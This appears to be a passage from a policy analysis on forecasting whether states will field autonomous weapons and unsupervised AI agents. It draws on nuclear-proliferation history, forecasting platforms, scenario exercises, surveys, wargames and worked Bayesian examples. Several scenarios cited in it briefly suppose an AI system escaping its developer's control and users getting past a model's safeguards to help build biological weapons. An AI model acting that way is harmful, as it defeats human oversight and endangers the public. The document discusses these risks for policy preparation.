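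None of those barriers exists for AI agents. No treaty bans them, and a protecting ally may ask for more autonomy. Building a nuclear bomb also takes years and a large industrial effort, while a target-lock module for a drone costs about $50 to $100. The nuclear record is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that the spread of a technology is inevitable, but it is weak evidence that states will show the same restraint with AI.

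Statistical models of past cases don't solve the problem. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) criticized statistical studies of nuclear weapons for relying on start and end dates that are hard to establish, and for leaving out prestige and the power of bureaucracies. They cautioned against rushing to use the results in policy. Leaving out bureaucratic power would be a serious flaw in a model of AI too, because a model that included only threats and technology would miss the effect of giving a four-star officer a budget that depends on autonomous warfare.

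### Forecasts about autonomous weapons

Forecasts about AI can err in the opposite direction and overestimate restraint. In July 2018, a question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked how many of the top ten AI companies would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected 6.23. When the question resolved that November, the answer was two (Anthony, 2018, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*).

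This is only one question, and it concerns companies rather than states. But these forecasters were looking only a few months ahead and still expected three times as much restraint as occurred. The nuclear forecasters generally expected too little. So no standard correction, such as "assume more restraint than the experts do", would have improved both sets of forecasts.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. They gave an 80 percent chance that "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, would kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. Seventeen forecasters predicted when a G-20 country would field fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human in the loop. Their median answer was April 2031, with a range from March 2029 to June 2036.

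The third forecast may have been out of date almost immediately. Russia belongs to the G-20, and Bondar thinks it has probably already used a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone, in combat. If a few experimental drones count as "fielding" a weapon, the forecast has probably already come true, though someone who requires mass production could reasonably wait until 2031 to say so.

The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus on questions about milestones in its Tool AI scenario and the companion scenario, with a $5,000 prize pool for comments. Writing questions like these requires turning a scenario into something people could observe. They would be more useful for judging a state's resolve if they also covered what it would do after an attack.

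### What scenario exercises can show

The most detailed official exercise is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). It scores five possible futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including "security", which includes whether AI remains controllable, and "adoption", which includes how much autonomy people give it.

| Scenario | Security | Adoption | Military use |
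|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 1 | Humans in the loop for most uses |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 3 | Humans in the loop, but much target selection takes seconds |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 4 | International rules keep humans in the loop for most uses |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 5 | Not specified |
| Take-Off | 1 | 4 | Rivals develop drone swarms that can fight without human intervention |

Neither score is a pure measure, since security also covers criminal misuse and adoption covers how widely people use AI. Separating them still helps, because Slow Burn and Transformation Economy have the same security score even though AI systems work under tight limits in the first and run whole projects in the second. None of the five scenarios is a tools-only future, since even in Slow Burn many office workers manage several agents.

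Three of the five scenarios keep humans in the loop for most or all military uses, but this doesn't mean there is a 60 percent chance of that happening, because the office chose the scenarios for variety and gives no likelihoods. For the first version, in 2023, it combined five uncertainties, each with two extremes, in 32 ways. It removed the implausible combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The scenarios also assume that the UK government takes no new action, so that officials can test their own policies against them. A minister could use them to check whether a rule on human approval would survive in the Take-Off scenario, but not to predict whether Britain will adopt one.

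The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many develop it. In "Plateau", progress stalls in 2026, defense analysts decide that AI won't provide a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. In the two-state game, this would lower v₁ (the advantage from being the only one with agents) and make it easier for states to keep using tools. The stall hasn't happened so far. The Government Office for Science notes that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A forecast about delegation based on what models could do in 2024 would have been badly out of date within two years.

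*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways states might respond to advanced AI. Governments may regulate lightly, the United States may race for control through a national project, states may hold each other back by threatening sabotage, or states may together build the means to halt frontier AI and then use them. The institute rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in the first two cases, medium in the third and low in the fourth, which it favors.

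The institute prefers a halt but doesn't predict one, and it calls a halt difficult to implement. Its one actual prediction is that light regulation won't last, because governments will get more involved as AI becomes strategically important. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic fits this prediction well. But these scenarios concern who may develop the most powerful systems, so a state could join a halt and presumably still keep its existing drones, including any that pick their own targets.

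At a 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, participants worked out what would push the world toward each of four futures, then made forecasts about those developments. They put the chance of more than ten actors at the frontier of AI in 2030 at 51 or 68 percent, depending on computer hardware policy. Comparing two policies like this is more useful to a government than a scenario alone, but only five or six people answered each question on average. With five people, the median is one person's answer, so the 17-point gap could disappear if that person changed their mind.

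The workshop's stories also show how detail can mislead, since each vivid detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but more likely to be wrong. In one story, China is at least five years behind and still has no language model as good as GPT-4 when the world agrees to a pause. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made that story obsolete by January 2025.

### Surveys, wargames and experiments

From April to June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts about AI and world order in 2035. It received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent expected little agreement between countries on rules for AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, while 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China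 would fragment them.

So the experts expected two kinds of crisis to have opposite effects, as the two-state game would predict. But common rules for AI could allow supervised agents, so the result doesn't show that anyone expected an accident to lead to a return to tool-style AI. The sample was also narrow. The council recruited its own members and members of a network of foreign policy institutes. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were at least 65 years old.

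*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews done for OpenAI with senior national security leaders, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI would change their field. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told the interviewers that AI's effect on the military would depend less on the technology than on how well the military absorbed it. If Danzig is right, a forecaster should look at training, maintenance and purchasing as closely as at the latest models. An army may fail to deploy AI agents because it can't get them to work, and outsiders may mistake this for restraint.

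A wargame puts people under pressure that a questionnaire can't reproduce. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), the research organization RAND had players work through a future crisis in Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This is a plausible warning about what could happen after states deploy agents. We can't use it to estimate how likely states are to deploy them, because the game began with the agents already in place and was only one game with one group of players.

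Survey experiments are better at isolating a cause because researchers randomly vary one detail of a description and compare the answers. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, or if the weapons would protect US troops. A politician who promises restraint in peacetime may therefore find the public more supportive of such weapons once a rival has them. But the public rarely decides what an army buys, and people who answer a hypothetical question may feel differently after a real attack or accident.

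### What secrecy hides

Outsiders learned about the 2026 change in US targeting doctrine only because Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished document. Decisions not to deploy something are usually even harder to see. Suppose ten states consider an autonomous weapon, four deploy it and six decide against it. If the public learns about three of the deployments and one of the refusals, the deployment rate among known cases is 75 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent. Nuclear weapons experts had a similar problem with countries they forgot.

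A state can also have reasons to hide restraint. If its army has decided not to let drones choose targets, it may still want the enemy to believe that jamming the drones won't stop them. Other governments may exaggerate their restraint to avoid criticism. A forecaster therefore can't assume that official statements consistently overstate or consistently understate restraint.

### Questions that nobody can settle

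Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will France keep a human in the loop?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which decisions count and whether 20 seconds of a person's attention is enough.

Forecasters had trouble defining what counts as going nuclear. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and Israel had weapons that it didn't acknowledge. So they asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and conduct at least one verifiable test explosion. With AI, no instrument can detect from abroad that an army has removed the approval step from its software.

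A better question might be whether, by the end of 2028, France will publicly acknowledge that a weapon it used in combat selected its own target after losing contact with its operator. Two honest people would probably agree on the answer. But the answer would partly depend on how open France is, since "no" could mean either that France did not use such a weapon or that it did not disclose it. Several narrow questions, for example about purchases, doctrine and wreckage, would give a better picture than one broad question.

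### Few cases and quick reversals

Forecasters have few past cases to learn from, and many of them are connected. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the five correct "yes" answers on nuclear weapons over 25 years came from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997. Pakistan's tests in 1998 also followed India's, so even these three cases weren't independent. Russia and Ukraine have adopted target lock in the same war and copy each other's successes, so counting them as two independent cases of states choosing autonomy would overstate the evidence.

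AI policy can also reverse much faster than a state's nuclear status. The two rulings on Anthropic came less than a month apart, and each would have given forecasters good reason to revise their estimates about suppliers' limits. After an election, a new US president replaced the previous one's memorandum on AI and national security, while Australia reversed its position on binding rules within a year without a change of government.

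Because of such reversals, "will it ever?" and "will it be doing so on a given date?" can have very different answers. Suppose that a state without unsupervised agents has a 10 percent chance each year of starting to use them. The chance that it starts at least once in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. Now suppose that once the state has such agents, it has a 30 percent chance each year of withdrawing them, perhaps after an accident or an election. The chance that it is using them at the end of the tenth year is then only about 25 percent. Someone who hears "65 percent" and someone who hears "25 percent" would prepare for quite different futures, though both numbers describe the same state.

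People tend to underestimate how quickly small yearly risks add up, as Tetlock and colleagues point out. A general who sees a 10 percent chance of a policy change each year may be surprised that one is more likely than not within seven years.

### A crisis of unknown type

A forecaster usually knows that some crisis is likely but not which one. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, describe three that the US government should prepare for. In one, a company uses AI to speed up its AI research until it loses control of the system. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards and use the model to develop biological weapons.

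These emergencies would push a government in different directions. Losing control of an agent is a strong argument for limiting agents. Theft of a model gives a rival new abilities, which raises p, the chance that the rival will use agents, and makes restraint harder. The biological emergency could involve a tool, because a chatbot that only answers questions could still help someone make a weapon. The government would then probably restrict who may use the model and what it may answer, but might not add limits on ordinary agents.

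An average forecast hides how much a state's choice depends on the kind of crisis it faces. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of deploying unsupervised agents after an attack from abroad and a 10 percent chance after an accident with its own system. If both crises are equally likely, the average is 35 percent, which is much too low after an attack and much too high after an accident. A separate forecast for each crisis would be more useful, and a government could prepare for both.

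Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for their emergency plans in advance. If a government published some of these triggers, forecasters would have more evidence about what it would do. Officials could still ignore the plan, but they would have to explain why.

### Updating on a pledge and a budget

Forecasters can at least state how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, did this with a Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence using probabilities, to estimate how likely a state is to seek nuclear weapons. The model drew on technical factors, such as access to fissile material, and social ones, such as leadership and national identity.

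A much simpler version works for AI, shown here with invented numbers. If 30 of 100 states in similar danger will field unsupervised agents within five years, then the prior, meaning the chance that a given state is one of them before anything else is known about it, is 30 percent.

Now the state pledges to keep AI under human control. Suppose that 80 percent of the states that will field unsupervised agents make such a pledge, and 90 percent of those that won't. That is 24 of the 30 and 63 of the 70. Of the 87 states that make the pledge, 24 will field the agents anyway, so the chance is

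(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

The pledge lowers the estimate only from 30 to 28 percent, because nearly every state makes it. A funded program that outsiders can see is stronger evidence. Suppose 70 percent of the states that will field unsupervised agents have one, compared with 20 percent of the others. Out of 100 states, that is 21 of the 30 that will field such agents and 14 of the 70 that won't, so a state with a visible program has a 60 percent chance of fielding them (21 out of 35). If it has also made the pledge, the chance is about 57 percent, provided the pledge and the program are independent within each group. They may not be, since a government may announce a program and promise human control in the same speech.

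A pledge would matter more if it constrained the state that made it. For example, 20 percent of the states that will field unsupervised agents, and 60 percent of the rest, might promise to require human approval before every lethal attack and to allow foreign inspectors into their drone factories. Such a promise would lower the estimated chance that a state will field unsupervised agents from 30 to about 13 percent.

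Budgets can be ambiguous too, because money for "unmanned systems" may pay for remotely piloted drones. If 50 percent of the states that won't field unsupervised agents had such a program, instead of 20 percent, finding one would raise the estimate to only 38 percent.

The absence of a visible program is informative only if outsiders would normally see one. With the original numbers, seeing no program lowers the estimate from 30 to 14 percent. In a secretive state, outsiders might see a program in only 10 percent of the cases where the state will field the agents and 5 percent of the cases where it won't. Seeing none would then lower the estimate only from 30 to 29 percent. China's silence about its plans should reassure an observer much less than the same silence from a country whose parliament debates every large purchase.

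The prior and the other numbers are guesses. The nuclear study's 12 percent would be a poor prior here because autonomous software is much cheaper than a bomb. Writing the guesses down lets people who disagree see whether they differ about the state or only about how much weight to give a pledge.

### What to watch in a given state

The most useful signs are ones that would look different depending on what the state intends, and that are expensive to fake:

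- How many machines each operator must handle in its purchase orders, since nobody can fly 50 drones by remote control.
- How many people review the software's recommendations, and how long they have for each.
- Whether it pays for ways to keep people involved, such as fiber-optic drones or night shifts for network defenders.
- What its drones do in exercises when they lose contact with their operators.
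- Who can waive the rule on human approval, and how often they have done so.
- Whether it tests its stop switches and keeps usable logs. These are signs of control over agents, and don't mean that the state will keep to tools.
- What it did after its last serious accident. It may have withdrawn the system, added supervision, or merely fixed the fault and carried on.
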